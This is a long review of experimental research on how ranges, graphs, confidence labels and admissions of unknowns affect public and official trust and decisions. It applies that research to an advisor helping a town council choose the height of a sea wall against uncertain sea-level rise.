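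Joslyn and Savelli have also tested a bracket that marks the range with an 80 percent chance of containing a temperature. A reader could mistake the ends of the bracket for the day's high and low. Similarly, a councillor might mistake a shaded band of sea levels for the difference between high and low tide.

Many experiments can't detect this mistake because the researchers tell participants at the start that the picture shows uncertainty. An advisor should tell its readers this too, in a sentence such as "the sea will end up at one level, probably somewhere in this band".

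### Which values in a range seem likeliest

A reader given only a range must guess which of its values are most likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) studied these guesses for forecasts in *At Home on the Range?*. As EFSA describes the experiments, people chose whether all values in a range were equally likely, the middle values were more likely, or the extremes were more likely. Without other clues, roughly as many people chose equal chances as chose the middle, and a few chose the extremes. People who were better with numbers more often chose the middle. Answers were similar whether the range described a quantity, such as temperature, or a probability. When Dieckmann and colleagues added a best estimate and a confidence level, fewer people chose equal chances or the extremes.

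Some readers take the worst figure in a range as the true one. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early experiment by Johnson and Slovic in which participants read about a chemical in drinking water. They were told that the most likely cancer risk was 1 in a million but that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was the correct one.

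In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found that people's worldviews and motivations affected which values in a range they thought most likely, and that differences in numerical skill did not explain this. The effect shrank when a graph made the right interpretation clear, and EFSA reports that it disappeared in one instance.

Such guesses could determine the height of the sea wall. A councillor who treats every value between 2 and 15 percent as equally likely will average them to 8.5 percent, which is below the break-even probability of 10 percent, and favour the low wall. A colleague with a house on the seafront may assume 15 percent and favour the high wall.

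Adding a best estimate to a range helps, but it can mislead readers when the range comes from rival models. Neither model A nor model B supports a value between 2 and 15 percent, so the few readers who expect a value at one of the extremes are correct here. An advisor that gives 8.5 percent should call it an average.

### Dotplots and other graphs

A quantile dotplot shows how probability is spread across a range, using a small number of dots that each stand for an equal share of the probability. In a 20-dot plot of next winter's highest surge, each dot represents a 5 percent chance. The dots pile up around 2.5 metres and thin out towards 2 and 3. Two lie above 2.8 metres, so a councillor can count them and see that the surge has about a 10 percent chance of passing that height.

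Joslyn and Savelli describe a 2018 experiment in which people used forecasts of a bus's arrival to decide when to be at the stop. Some saw a single time, some read a sentence stating the chance that the bus would come later than a certain minute, and others saw one of five graphs. People who received uncertainty information made better decisions than people who saw a single time. Dotplots and cumulative curves (the type of curve that makes up a p-box) worked best overall. The sentence contained less information but did about as well at some probability levels.

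In another 2018 experiment, people had to combine conflicting estimates of the same value from several sensors. Those who saw only point estimates tended to take a simple average. Those who also saw the uncertainty gave more weight to the reliable sensors, and they did this better with dotplots or probability curves than with confidence intervals.

Other results are less encouraging. In a shipping task, people made similar decisions whether they saw graphs of ice thickness or read a phrase such as "30% chance of ice >1 m thick". The graph that drew each possible outcome as a separate line made the forecast look more uncertain than the other graphs did. Coloured maps of tornado risk prompted more protective action than ordinary warnings only when the chance was above 50 or 60 percent. Below that they made little difference, and most of the dangers that worry the council have low probabilities.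 An advisor also can't choose a format by asking the council which one is clearest. In one study, which graph people thought they understood best was largely unrelated to how well they understood it.

An advisor needs a probability distribution to draw a dotplot, and for the Antarctic ice it has several. It could draw a 100-dot plot for each model, with 2 dots for severe rise under model A and 15 under model B. The bus and sensor experiments don't show whether readers would understand from these plots that the models disagree.

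### What ranges do to trust

Some scientists hesitate to discuss uncertainty, partly because they fear it will make them look incompetent and reduce public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

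In the first experiment, 1,122 people read one number about UK unemployment, tigers in India or past global warming. Some saw only the number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range had no reliable effect on trust in the number, but the sentence reduced trust by one point on a seven-point scale.

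Across the four online experiments, a range with a best estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the explicit sentence lowered it by 0.55. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people behind the number, while the range had no reliable effect on trust in them. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 thought the figure less certain than readers who saw no range, but trusted it about as much.

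In one experiment, a range without a best estimate reduced trust in the figures, which is another reason for an advisor to give both. The word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty either.

Van der Bles and colleagues also tested whether political attitudes change how people respond to uncertainty. People with negative views of immigration trusted a migration figure less than others did, but the uncertainty information affected both groups similarly. This is compatible with the findings of Dieckmann and colleagues, because van der Bles and colleagues measured trust, not which values people thought most likely, and usually gave their readers a best estimate.

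All five studies concerned past or present facts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) followed them with two experiments on COVID-19 figures in early 2020. The first, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, used a present fact, the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care (17 percent, with a range of 10 to 34). The second, with 2,309 people, compared the current number of daily deaths in the UK with a forecast for the following week.

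| Experiment | What the number described | Number alone | With a range | With a sentence admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | Past and present facts | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Present fact | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | Present fact or one-week forecast | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

The figures are average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much people trusted the number. In the UK experiment, the effects on trust did not differ reliably between the current figure and the forecast.

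A range may reduce trust only a little, partly because readers pay little attention to it. In the UK experiment, people who saw a range of 371 to 1,081 deaths for the coming week thought the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only the central figure of 591. In the earlier experiments, readers did notice the ranges, though less than they noticed the sentence that expressed uncertainty in words. That sentence was also vague about the size of the uncertainty, so its vagueness may have lowered trust, rather than its use of words.

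Evidence about forecasts is thinner and less consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Joslyn and Savelli, by contrast, report that stating uncertainty numerically in weather forecasts increased trust and softened the effect of wrong forecasts. Weather forecasts may be a favourable case because people soon find out what happened, whereas a council will wait decades to learn whether a range for 2100 was justified.

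People who learn that a number is more uncertain than it looked should rely on it a little less, so a small loss of trust in the number is not necessarily a bad result.

### What the width of an interval leaves out

An interval conveys deep uncertainty poorly because its width reflects only the uncertainty included in the model behind it. If the town had forty winters of readings instead of ten, with the same average and standard deviation, its confidence interval would narrow to between 2.43 and 2.57 metres. But if someone had set the gauge's zero mark 20 centimetres wrong, the true average would be well outside that interval, and more readings would only narrow it around the wrong value. The forecast range of 2 to 3 metres has a similar weakness because it depends on future winters being like the last ten, which may be a reasonable assumption for next winter but not for the 2060s.

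Some statisticians want to rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals" for this reason. Lytsy and colleagues explain that such an interval contains the values compatible with the data "under the assumed model". They also report a dispute over another proposed name, "uncertainty interval", which critics think may hide sources of error that the calculation omits.

The choice of model for the ice is in dispute. A council that saw only one model's interval, however well calculated, would not learn that other models give different ones.

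Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows how much to widen an interval to allow for what the model omits. Readers might not notice a wider interval anyway. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's ratings of how uncertain it was did not reliably change. An advisor therefore has to explain in words whether a range is wide enough to affect the decision and which processes it leaves out.

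The trust experiments don't show how readers would respond to such an explanation. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, about a number, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it, and they tested only the direct kind. Uncertainty about the ice is largely indirect. An advisor's statement that its range omits the collapse of ice cliffs, and that nobody can say how much this would add, is closer to the vague sentence that lowered trust than to the range that lowered it only a little.

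## Experiments on admitting what cannot be known

Few experiments have tested how readers respond when told that nobody can say how much a range leaves out. The closest is *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019), which is about sea-level rise.

### A range of sea levels and an unpredictable storm

Howe and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Everyone read that scientists expect global warming to raise the oceans by about 4 feet (1.2 metres) over the next 100 years. One group read no other figure. A second group also read a worst case, that the sea could rise by as much as 7 feet, and a third read both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

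Half of the respondents then read a second passage, meant to convey uncertainty that scientists cannot remove. It said the full damage could not be measured because storm surge "could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways". According to Giesbrecht's *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, the passage also said that storms would grow more intense and that the ocean would surge as high as 20 feet along hundreds of miles of coast and suddenly flood cities.

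*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that giving both a best and a worst case raised the share of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points, compared with giving the 4-foot estimate alone. These readers also accepted the message more and, as Howe writes in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, saw sea-level rise as a more serious problem. When the storm passage followed, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than with the 4-foot estimate alone. Education and party made no difference to these results.

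The gap of nearly 13 points between the range with and without the storm passage is large, but the 4.9-point drop is much less certain. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had just under 200 people, and two groups of that size can easily differ by 5 points through chance. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) lists the combined message as having no significant effect. The passage therefore cancelled the benefit of the range, but it may not have left the scientists worse off than giving a single number would have.

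It is also unclear whether the admission caused the drop in trust. Giesbrecht reports that the storm passage made no difference when it followed the 4-foot estimate alone or the estimate with only a worst case. If people simply disliked hearing that something is unpredictable, trust should have fallen in those groups too. Howe and colleagues suspect that the passage drew attention to the worst case. Readers who had just been told that 7 feet was the limit may also have been confused to read about 20 feet of water. The passage combined a frightening description with an admission of ignorance about storm damage, not about the height of the sea. An experiment closer to the council's problem would tell people that the rise could exceed 7 feet and that nobody knows by how much.

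### Why "do not admit it" does not follow

Howe suggested that scientists could highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds "without overwhelming the public" with factors they can't quantify. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants the public to believe a prediction. But an advisor to a council has a different job, and the experiment didn't measure whether readers understood the risk or would have made a good decision.

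The message that earned less trust was more useful in this case. Sea walls are built mainly to hold back storm surges, which the forecast "4 feet, but between 1 and 7" leaves out. A council that heard only that forecast might build its wall too low, even if it trusted its advisor completely.

The most trusted message also gave its limits without any probability, implying that the sea could not rise by more than 7 feet. Even the IPCC's widest range for 2100 is not an absolute limit. An advisor that copied this wording could win trust by implying a firmer limit than the science supports. Howe and colleagues did not test messages that included the likelihood of each outcome.

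A reader may accept an admission of uncertainty and still not act on it. *Lost in Projection*, an analysis of climate risk assessments, found that 54 percent of them recognised sea-level rise as deeply uncertain, but only 8.3 percent of decisions accounted for this. Seventy-one percent of adaptation decisions relied on a single projection.

### Gaps, ranges and disagreements

Other experiments help show whether the result depends on the kind of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 of them, from 48 publications with almost 39,000 participants in total, and sorted the messages into four types.

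| What the message admits | Example | Publications with a positive effect | Publications with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in knowledge | "much remains unknown" | 6 | 7 |
| Limited precision, stated in numbers | "7–15 cm" or "a 65% chance" | 7 | 0 |
| Disagreement among experts or studies | "some scientists disagree" | 0 | 17 |
| That science may later change its answer | the best information now, but it may change | 2 | 1 |

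The table leaves out the many results that showed no effect. "Positive" means that people believed the message more, found its source more credible or became more willing to follow its advice. The review excluded experiments on whether people understood the message, so a message that persuaded people of something false would count as a success, as it would in Howe and colleagues' study.

The zero for numerical uncertainty is slightly too favorable, because in one of those publications, by Johnson and Slovic, people who saw a range trusted the source more but thought it less expert. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* uses this result to argue that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but less competent. A single question about trust may miss both changes.

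The first row matters most for irreducible uncertainty, but it combines admissions that nobody has done the research yet with admissions that nobody may ever know the answer, because Gustafson and Rice count both as gaps in knowledge. The row includes Howe and colleagues' storm passage alongside messages that only call for more research. Its mixed results therefore can't show how readers respond to being told that something is unknowable.

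Telling readers that experts disagree has had the worst results, though some of the negative effects may show that readers understood correctly. In seven of the 17 publications, the only negative effects were that readers felt less certain or thought the experts were less certain. Readers should come away with that impression when experts really do disagree, as they do about ice cliffs, and a council that feels less sure after hearing about that disagreement is better informed. The impression is harmful in experiments about vaccines and autism, where the disagreement is largely manufactured.

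How an advisor describes a dispute may still matter. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which readers were told either that half of experts saw a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it, or that all the experts agreed the matter was uncertain. The experts lost more credibility in the first case. An advisor could tell the council that glaciologists agree they can't yet predict whether the cliffs will collapse, provided that is true. If some glaciologists are confident that the cliffs will collapse and others that they won't, the council needs to hear that instead.

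Many of the experiments were small, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking effect than a dull one. Gustafson and Rice's own larger experiment (2019, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*) tested all four types on more than 2,200 Americans. Disagreement had some negative effects on the topic of climate change, but not on food labelling or dangerous machinery. The other three types had no significant effects.

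Two newer analyses pooled the sizes of the effects as well as counting them. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Of these, 23 found no significant effect in either direction. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. Reporting disagreement lowered support for the message's position by 0.12 standard deviations, and reporting technical uncertainty lowered it by 0.15, but neither affected credibility.

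The result for technical uncertainty seems to contradict the zero in the table. This may be partly because the two teams sorted messages differently. Guo and colleagues count the sentence "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as technical uncertainty, whereas Gustafson and Rice count it as a gap in knowledge. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, that sentence lowered trust, so moving it from one category to the other changes the results for both.

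On average, admitting uncertainty reduces trust in a source only slightly or not at all. An advisor that hides its uncertainty to protect its reputation avoids a small loss of trust at most, and it may lose more if its confident answer turns out to be wrong.

### When a confident claim fails

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this in November 2020, before people had heard much about how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked. They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine.

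In the confident version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60 percent effective, would significantly reduce infections, and would allow the government to lift its restrictions. In the cautious version, the representative said that the vaccine was between 50 and 70 percent effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. The representative added that there might be things "we don't know yet about the vaccine", called it the best available option, and said it would "hopefully" reduce infections, after which the restrictions might end. All participants then imagined that a week later they read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40 percent.

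The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but more among those who had heard the confident version, whose trust ended 0.34 standard deviations lower. Their willingness to be vaccinated also dropped more, although the final difference in intentions between the groups could have been due to chance.

The cautious announcement openly admitted unknowns but did not lower trust at first, whereas the storm passage in Howe and colleagues' experiment did. One likely reason is that people already knew the science was unsettled during a pandemic. They also started with little trust in the government's handling of the crisis, 2.1 on a five-point scale, so trust had less room to fall.

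The later difference has several possible causes. The cautious speaker gave a range, a reason and a recommendation, and Batteux and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these. The cautious speaker had also promised less about restrictions and was less wrong, because 40 percent is 10 points below the range but 20 points below the confident figure. The experiment is good evidence that a cautious package holds up better than a confident one when bad news arrives, but it doesn't show which part of the package to copy.

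Batteux and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. People who learned that a terrorist attack had happened blamed intelligence forecasters less if the forecasters had stated their uncertainty, and investors trusted financial forecasters less when a forecast given without uncertainty turned out wrong. A study of geological forecasts found no such difference. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, of whom 265 said scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61 percent of those 265 felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainties. People don't always know why they distrust something, so the survey is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

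The "week" in Batteux and colleagues' study lasted only as long as it took to read the next page, and a council may forget what its advisor said years ago. But the council will hear conflicting news before 2100. The IPCC has changed how it treats the ice in almost every assessment since 1990, so a firm figure given today will probably look wrong well before the wall needs replacing.

### Labels for the quality of evidence

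Some organisations label weak evidence, as the IPCC does with "low confidence". Medical reviewers use a similar system, GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence from very low to high. A label could help the council distinguish an 8.5 percent estimate based on long records from one based on a disputed model, if readers know what to do with the label.

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, ran two experiments with 2,140 Americans. Participants saw a graphic of the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 with and without eye protection. Everyone saw the same chances, but the graphic described the evidence as either low or high quality. In the first experiment, with 949 people, the label changed all three main ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

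| Rating | "Low" label | "High" label |
|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy the information is | 4.11 | 4.74 |
| How effective eye protection is | 4.16 | 4.64 |
| How likely the person is to wear it | 3.47 | 3.85 |

Using the word "certainty" instead of "quality" to describe the evidence in the graphic made no difference to these ratings, although people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

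The second experiment added a group that saw no label. These people responded much like those who saw "high". Compared with the no-label group, people who saw "low" trusted the information less, by 0.25 standard deviations, and thought eye protection less effective, by 0.19. Readers therefore assume that evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise. Under the IPCC's rule, a likelihood without a confidence rating implies high confidence, and ordinary readers make the same assumption even if they have never heard of the rule. An advisor that gives a figure without saying that the evidence for it is weak will probably mislead them.

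Schneider and colleagues describe a dilemma between being open about poor evidence and keeping people's trust. Losing trust is less troubling for an advisor than for a health campaign, because people should trust poor evidence less, and labeling it as poor would be useless if their trust didn't change.

The change in perceived effectiveness is harder to judge. People who saw "low" thought less of the treatment as well as the research, though the graphic showed the same benefit. This is sensible for a claimed benefit, since a benefit found only in weak studies may not exist. Discounting a danger in the same way could do harm. If the advisor reports model B's 15 percent chance of severe sea-level rise with "low confidence", a councillor who discounts it to 8 percent will favour the low wall, although low confidence means the true chance could just as well be above 15 percent.

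The IPCC experts surveyed by Kause and colleagues moved their readings towards 50 percent instead, which would mean reading a 15 percent chance as higher. The two studies differ in readers, subject and questions, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that people take a confidence label into account but may move the probability in either direction. Neither study shows how the public reads a number with such a label, because Schneider and colleagues' main questions did not ask what probability people took from the graphic, and Kause and colleagues asked experts about verbal expressions. Until someone tests this directly, an advisor should spell out what "low confidence" means, for example by adding that the real chance could be well above or well below 15 percent.

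### What makes an admission useful

If an advisor says only that "the effect of the ice is uncertain", the council has to guess why it is uncertain, how uncertain it is, and what to do about it. An advisor can answer each of these questions, but researchers have tested some kinds of answers much more than others.

The evidence best supports giving a range wherever one can be estimated. Ranges did better than vague sentences in the experiments on trust, and Kerr and colleagues advise communicators not to replace a quantified uncertainty with a general statement that some uncertainty exists. They cite an experiment in which people trusted officials less after reading that the officials were "not exactly sure how effective" a new influenza vaccine would be. But an honest advisor on sea level must give a range and then add that something important lies outside it. Howe and colleagues tested a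 message of roughly that form, and it earned less trust than the range alone. A calmer statement might do better, because their storm passage was so alarming, but this is a guess.

Some evidence supports explaining why an estimate is uncertain. Readers who aren't given a reason tend to assume an unflattering one. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* cites research by Johnson in which the most common explanations for a range of risk estimates were the experts' self-interest and incompetence. Gustafson and Rice describe a 750-person experiment on earthquake risk in which scientists who explained the limitations of their estimate gained trust. In another experiment, cited by Kerr and colleagues, a note that an estimate of Britain's national income would probably be revised as new information came in had no effect on trust in its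 source. But giving a reason is not always enough, since the storm passage included one too.

Advisors have the least evidence about the effects of telling people what they can still do. The main worry is that admitting uncertainty will make people give up, but whether it does seems to depend on what the advisor admits. In research listed by Gustafson and Rice, news stories that mentioned the limitations of cancer research made 1,082 students less fatalistic about cancer. In a later experiment with 880 people, disagreement among experts made readers more fatalistic about preventing cancer, while gaps in knowledge had no significant effect. In two small experiments on climate change, with a total of 208 students, uncertainty made people more willing to act when the message stressed what they could gain. None of these studies paired an admission of uncertainty with a plan for coping with that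 uncertainty.

For the ice, a message with all three parts might be: "Scientists can't give a reliable probability that the ice cliffs will collapse, because there is little evidence and experts disagree about what it means. If emissions are very high, the most pessimistic projection gives a 17 percent chance that the sea will rise by more than 1.6 metres by 2100. The town can build a wall today that it can raise later, and watch the tide gauge to decide when." Of the messages tested in these studies, Batteux and colleagues' cautious announcement comes closest, but its "best available option" was a vaccine to accept or refuse, not a plan that people could change as they learned more.

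## Studies of officials and other professional decision makers

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, but the council's members and staff make decisions for a living. Experience might help them read a forecast or make them slower to change their minds. A few researchers have tested people with similar jobs, mainly climate negotiators and national security officials.

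### What climate negotiators did with a forecast

*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. Each estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be less than 2 °C, 2 to 3 °C, 3 to 4 °C, or more than 4 °C. They then saw 30 climate models' projections for one emissions path and gave their probabilities again, assuming the world would follow that path.

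Everyone saw a box covering the middle 90 percent of the projections, with a line at the average. One group saw only this, a second also saw a dot for each model whose projection fell outside the box, and a third also saw a dot for every model.

About 19 percent of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly, and 61 percent moved towards them. Another 18 percent changed none of their answers. On a measure where 0 means two sets of probabilities are identical, the policymakers' answers started 0.41 from the models' on average and ended 0.32 away. Their final answers were closer to their own first answers, at a distance of 0.21.

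Policymakers rated all three pictures equally credible, but people who saw the dots for every model were more likely to move their estimates towards the models' figures, except for warming above 4 °C. This is the most direct evidence that an advisor should show officials the individual estimates behind a range, such as the council's 2 and 15 percent. The evidence is limited because Bosetti and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates but did not test whether they understood why the models disagreed.

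They repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than 100 European business students who had spent months preparing for a mock climate negotiation. The students began with similar beliefs but ended closer to the models' figures, and 25 percent adopted those figures almost exactly. The choice of picture made no difference to them. A designer who tested the pictures only on students would have concluded that the dots didn't help.

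Policymakers were more confident in their first estimates than the students were, which may be one reason they revised them less. Negotiators revised their estimates less than the other policymakers did, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their countries' positions. Some people may also have forgotten to assume the stated emissions, so their answers still included doubts about what governments would do.

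Bosetti and colleagues are too strict in arguing that anyone without special knowledge should simply have adopted the models' figures. The IPCC didn't take its sea-level models' range at face value in 2013, and a negotiator who left some extra probability outside the box may have been wise. The policymakers' arithmetic is harder to defend. Only 18 percent of them gave first estimates that added up to 100 percent, and the students did no better. The researchers rescaled the estimates that didn't add up.

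### Whether policymakers avoid unknown odds

At the same conference, Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, gave 80 people from 49 countries Ellsberg's choice between betting on an urn with a 50–50 mixture and betting on one with an unknown mixture. Participants could also say that they didn't mind which. Forty-three of them were negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups and universities.

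Two more urns helped to show why people chose as they did. A coin toss would decide whether one was filled entirely with red balls or entirely with black. For the other, participants heard from two experts with excellent records, one who believed all the balls were red and one who believed all were black. Berger and Bosetti gave the same choices to 189 Italian university students.

| Urn offered as the alternative | Policymakers who preferred the 50–50 urn | Students who preferred the 50–50 urn |
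|---|---|---|
| Unknown mixture | 57.5% | 70.4% |
| Two experts who disagree | 51% | 62% |
| Coin toss | 30% | 17% |

Of the 41 policymakers who treated the coin-toss urn as equal to the 50–50 urn, 22 still preferred the 50–50 urn to the unknown one. The coin-toss urn gives exactly an even chance of winning, so people who avoid it may have miscalculated. If such errors explained ambiguity aversion, people who judged this urn correctly should not have minded the unknown urn either. The result weakens the view that ambiguity aversion is simply a mistake, though some policymakers may have avoided the unknown urn because they suspected that someone had rigged the bet.

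The urn with two experts most resembles the council's situation with models A and B. About half of the policymakers avoided it, 29 percent didn't mind, and 20 percent preferred it to known odds. So an advisor can't assume that officials want to pay extra to avoid ambiguity and has to ask the council how much the disagreement between models matters to it.

The difference between policymakers and students may have little to do with their jobs. Two-thirds of the students had taken classes on decisions under uncertainty. Each student also received money for one of the choices, while only one policymaker in 50 had a chance to win the €50 prize. The policymakers were volunteers, and even if they had been a random sample, the true share of policymakers who avoid unknown odds could easily be anywhere from 47 to 68 percent. Unlike the council, nobody in either group could lose money.

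### Numbers and words in national security decisions

US intelligence agencies have often told analysts to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not condone the use of percentages. A common worry is that numbers make guesses look scientific, leading officials to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with fictional decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and help for local forces fighting insurgents. In the middle version of the rescue, some readers learned that there was a 65 percent chance that the hostages were in a certain compound, an 80 percent chance that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were there, and a 35 percent chance of harming civilians. Other readers saw "likely", "very likely" and "unlikely"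 instead of the numbers. Both groups read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information.

At the US Air Force's Air University, 199 officers and officials read this version. Their support for the raid averaged 5.33 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.52 with numbers. Numbers raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. They also reduced support for the same raid by 0.92 points among officials at the National War College and by 0.98 among members of the public who answered online.

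The effect was weaker elsewhere. The 208 War College officials judged all three kinds of decision, in more and less promising versions. Overall, the numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. Among the 1,458 online respondents, the drop was 0.45. Numbers did not consistently make people more willing to act in any scenario. This is good evidence against the fear that percentages push officials into rash decisions.

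The experiment by Friedman and colleagues doesn't show that numbers led to better decisions, because nobody could say whether the imaginary raid was worth attempting. Readers given numbers could multiply 65 percent by 80 percent to get a 52 percent chance of a successful rescue, which they couldn't do with "likely" and "very likely". But the numbers also replaced a reassuring "unlikely" with a "35 percent chance" of harming civilians, and a similar change of wording made people more cautious in the landslide experiment. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether their officials weighed the risks more carefully or disliked acting on numbers.

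The experiment is especially relevant because of its warning about incomplete information, since an honest advisor would attach a similar warning to its estimate of severe sea-level rise. The advisor should describe the estimate's weakness in plain words, because analysts and decision makers often struggle to define "confidence" separately from probability (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*).

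### How well officials judge their own certainty

Officials who interpret numerical probabilities well may still be poor at estimating them. Friedman and colleagues also asked the War College officials factual questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, along with a few forecasts. Those who answered in percentages were 14 percent less accurate than those who chose among seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Among the better-performing half of the officials, using percentages instead of phrases made no reliable difference to accuracy.

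*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) extended this work to 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries, who made over 63,000 estimates while attending four military colleges. In most classes more than 90 percent of students took part, so the results don't depend on a small group of volunteers. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

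Friedman scored the officials by squaring the gap between each stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of the officials would have done better by answering "50 percent" every time.

Members of the public were about as overconfident as officials. Statements that officials rated 95 percent likely were true 62 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for online respondents who took one of the same surveys. The figure was 85 percent for forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large public forecasting tournament, though they answered different questions.

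Before answering questions, some officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read this (lower scores are better). That is a useful improvement for so little effort, but they would still have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question. Nobody tested how long the effect lasted.

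The wording of a question also affected the officials' answers. Half of them might estimate the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State, while the other half estimated the chance that the Islamic State had killed more. The two groups' average estimates should add up to about 100 percent, but over 280 questions they came to 110 percent. If the council asks only whether the sea could rise by more than a metre, its members may overestimate that chance. An advisor can counter this by giving the chance of each outcome, including those that nobody asked about.

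These were quick answers to a survey. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote as part of its ordinary work, and those forecasts were underconfident. An office's habits may correct its members' overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. The survey is therefore better evidence about a councillor's first reaction than about a plan that engineers and lawyers have reviewed for months.

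### What officials say they want to be told

In *From scientific models to decisions*, Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 scientists and 15 decision makers who deal with natural hazards in New Zealand, to learn what each group expected from the other. The scientists talked mostly about data, assumptions and statistical distributions, while the decision makers wanted to know what the uncertainty meant for the action they had to take.

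Dhungana and colleagues conclude that decision makers seek certainty, but their interviews are more mixed. One official wanted a figure: "I really need you to tell me 40%, 80%." The same official thought scientists could admit that they didn't know what was going on, as long as they added "our best guess". Another complained that an earthquake forecast of 40 percent meant nothing without an advanced mathematics degree. A third combined a best case and a worst case with local experience.

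Several participants wanted to know where a result came from. One asked why scientists had picked one model out of three. Another thought it would have been more useful to hear that a flood model relied on old elevation data when a better survey existed than to get a number for the uncertainty. An AI advisor can supply such details, which would help a council decide whether to pay for a new survey.

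Some scientists preferred to withhold information about uncertainty. One said there was "no way" to explain all of it to a decision maker, and feared that people who heard too much would stop believing the models. Another said that officials like scenarios and can't understand probability distributions. Both sides saw value in scenarios, but an advisor that offered only a best and a worst case would leave out how likely each is.

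The study included 15 officials, some recruited through other participants' recommendations, so it can show the variety of requests but not how common each one is. It also can't show which requests, if met, would lead to better decisions. In experiments on graphs, people often misjudged which format they understood best, and officials may do the same.

### Whether officials can use uncertainty

The claim that officials can't use uncertainty has some support. Policymakers in Paris gave probabilities that didn't add up, and students at the military colleges were far too confident. Technical training doesn't prevent misreading either. The Institute of Medicine describes a survey of senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about the words "likely" and "not likely" to cause cancer. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied among advisers by a factor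 of about 10,000, and some advisers' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely".

But officials respond sensibly to uncertainty when they can see what it means for a choice. In the hostage, drone and aid scenarios, they generally supported actions with good odds and opposed those with poor ones. A clearer format can also make a difficult calculation easier. The Institute of Medicine reports an experiment in which doctors had to combine several probabilities to interpret a screening test for bowel cancer. Only 1 of 24 got the right answer when given percentages, compared with 16 of 24 when given counts such as "30 out of 10,000".

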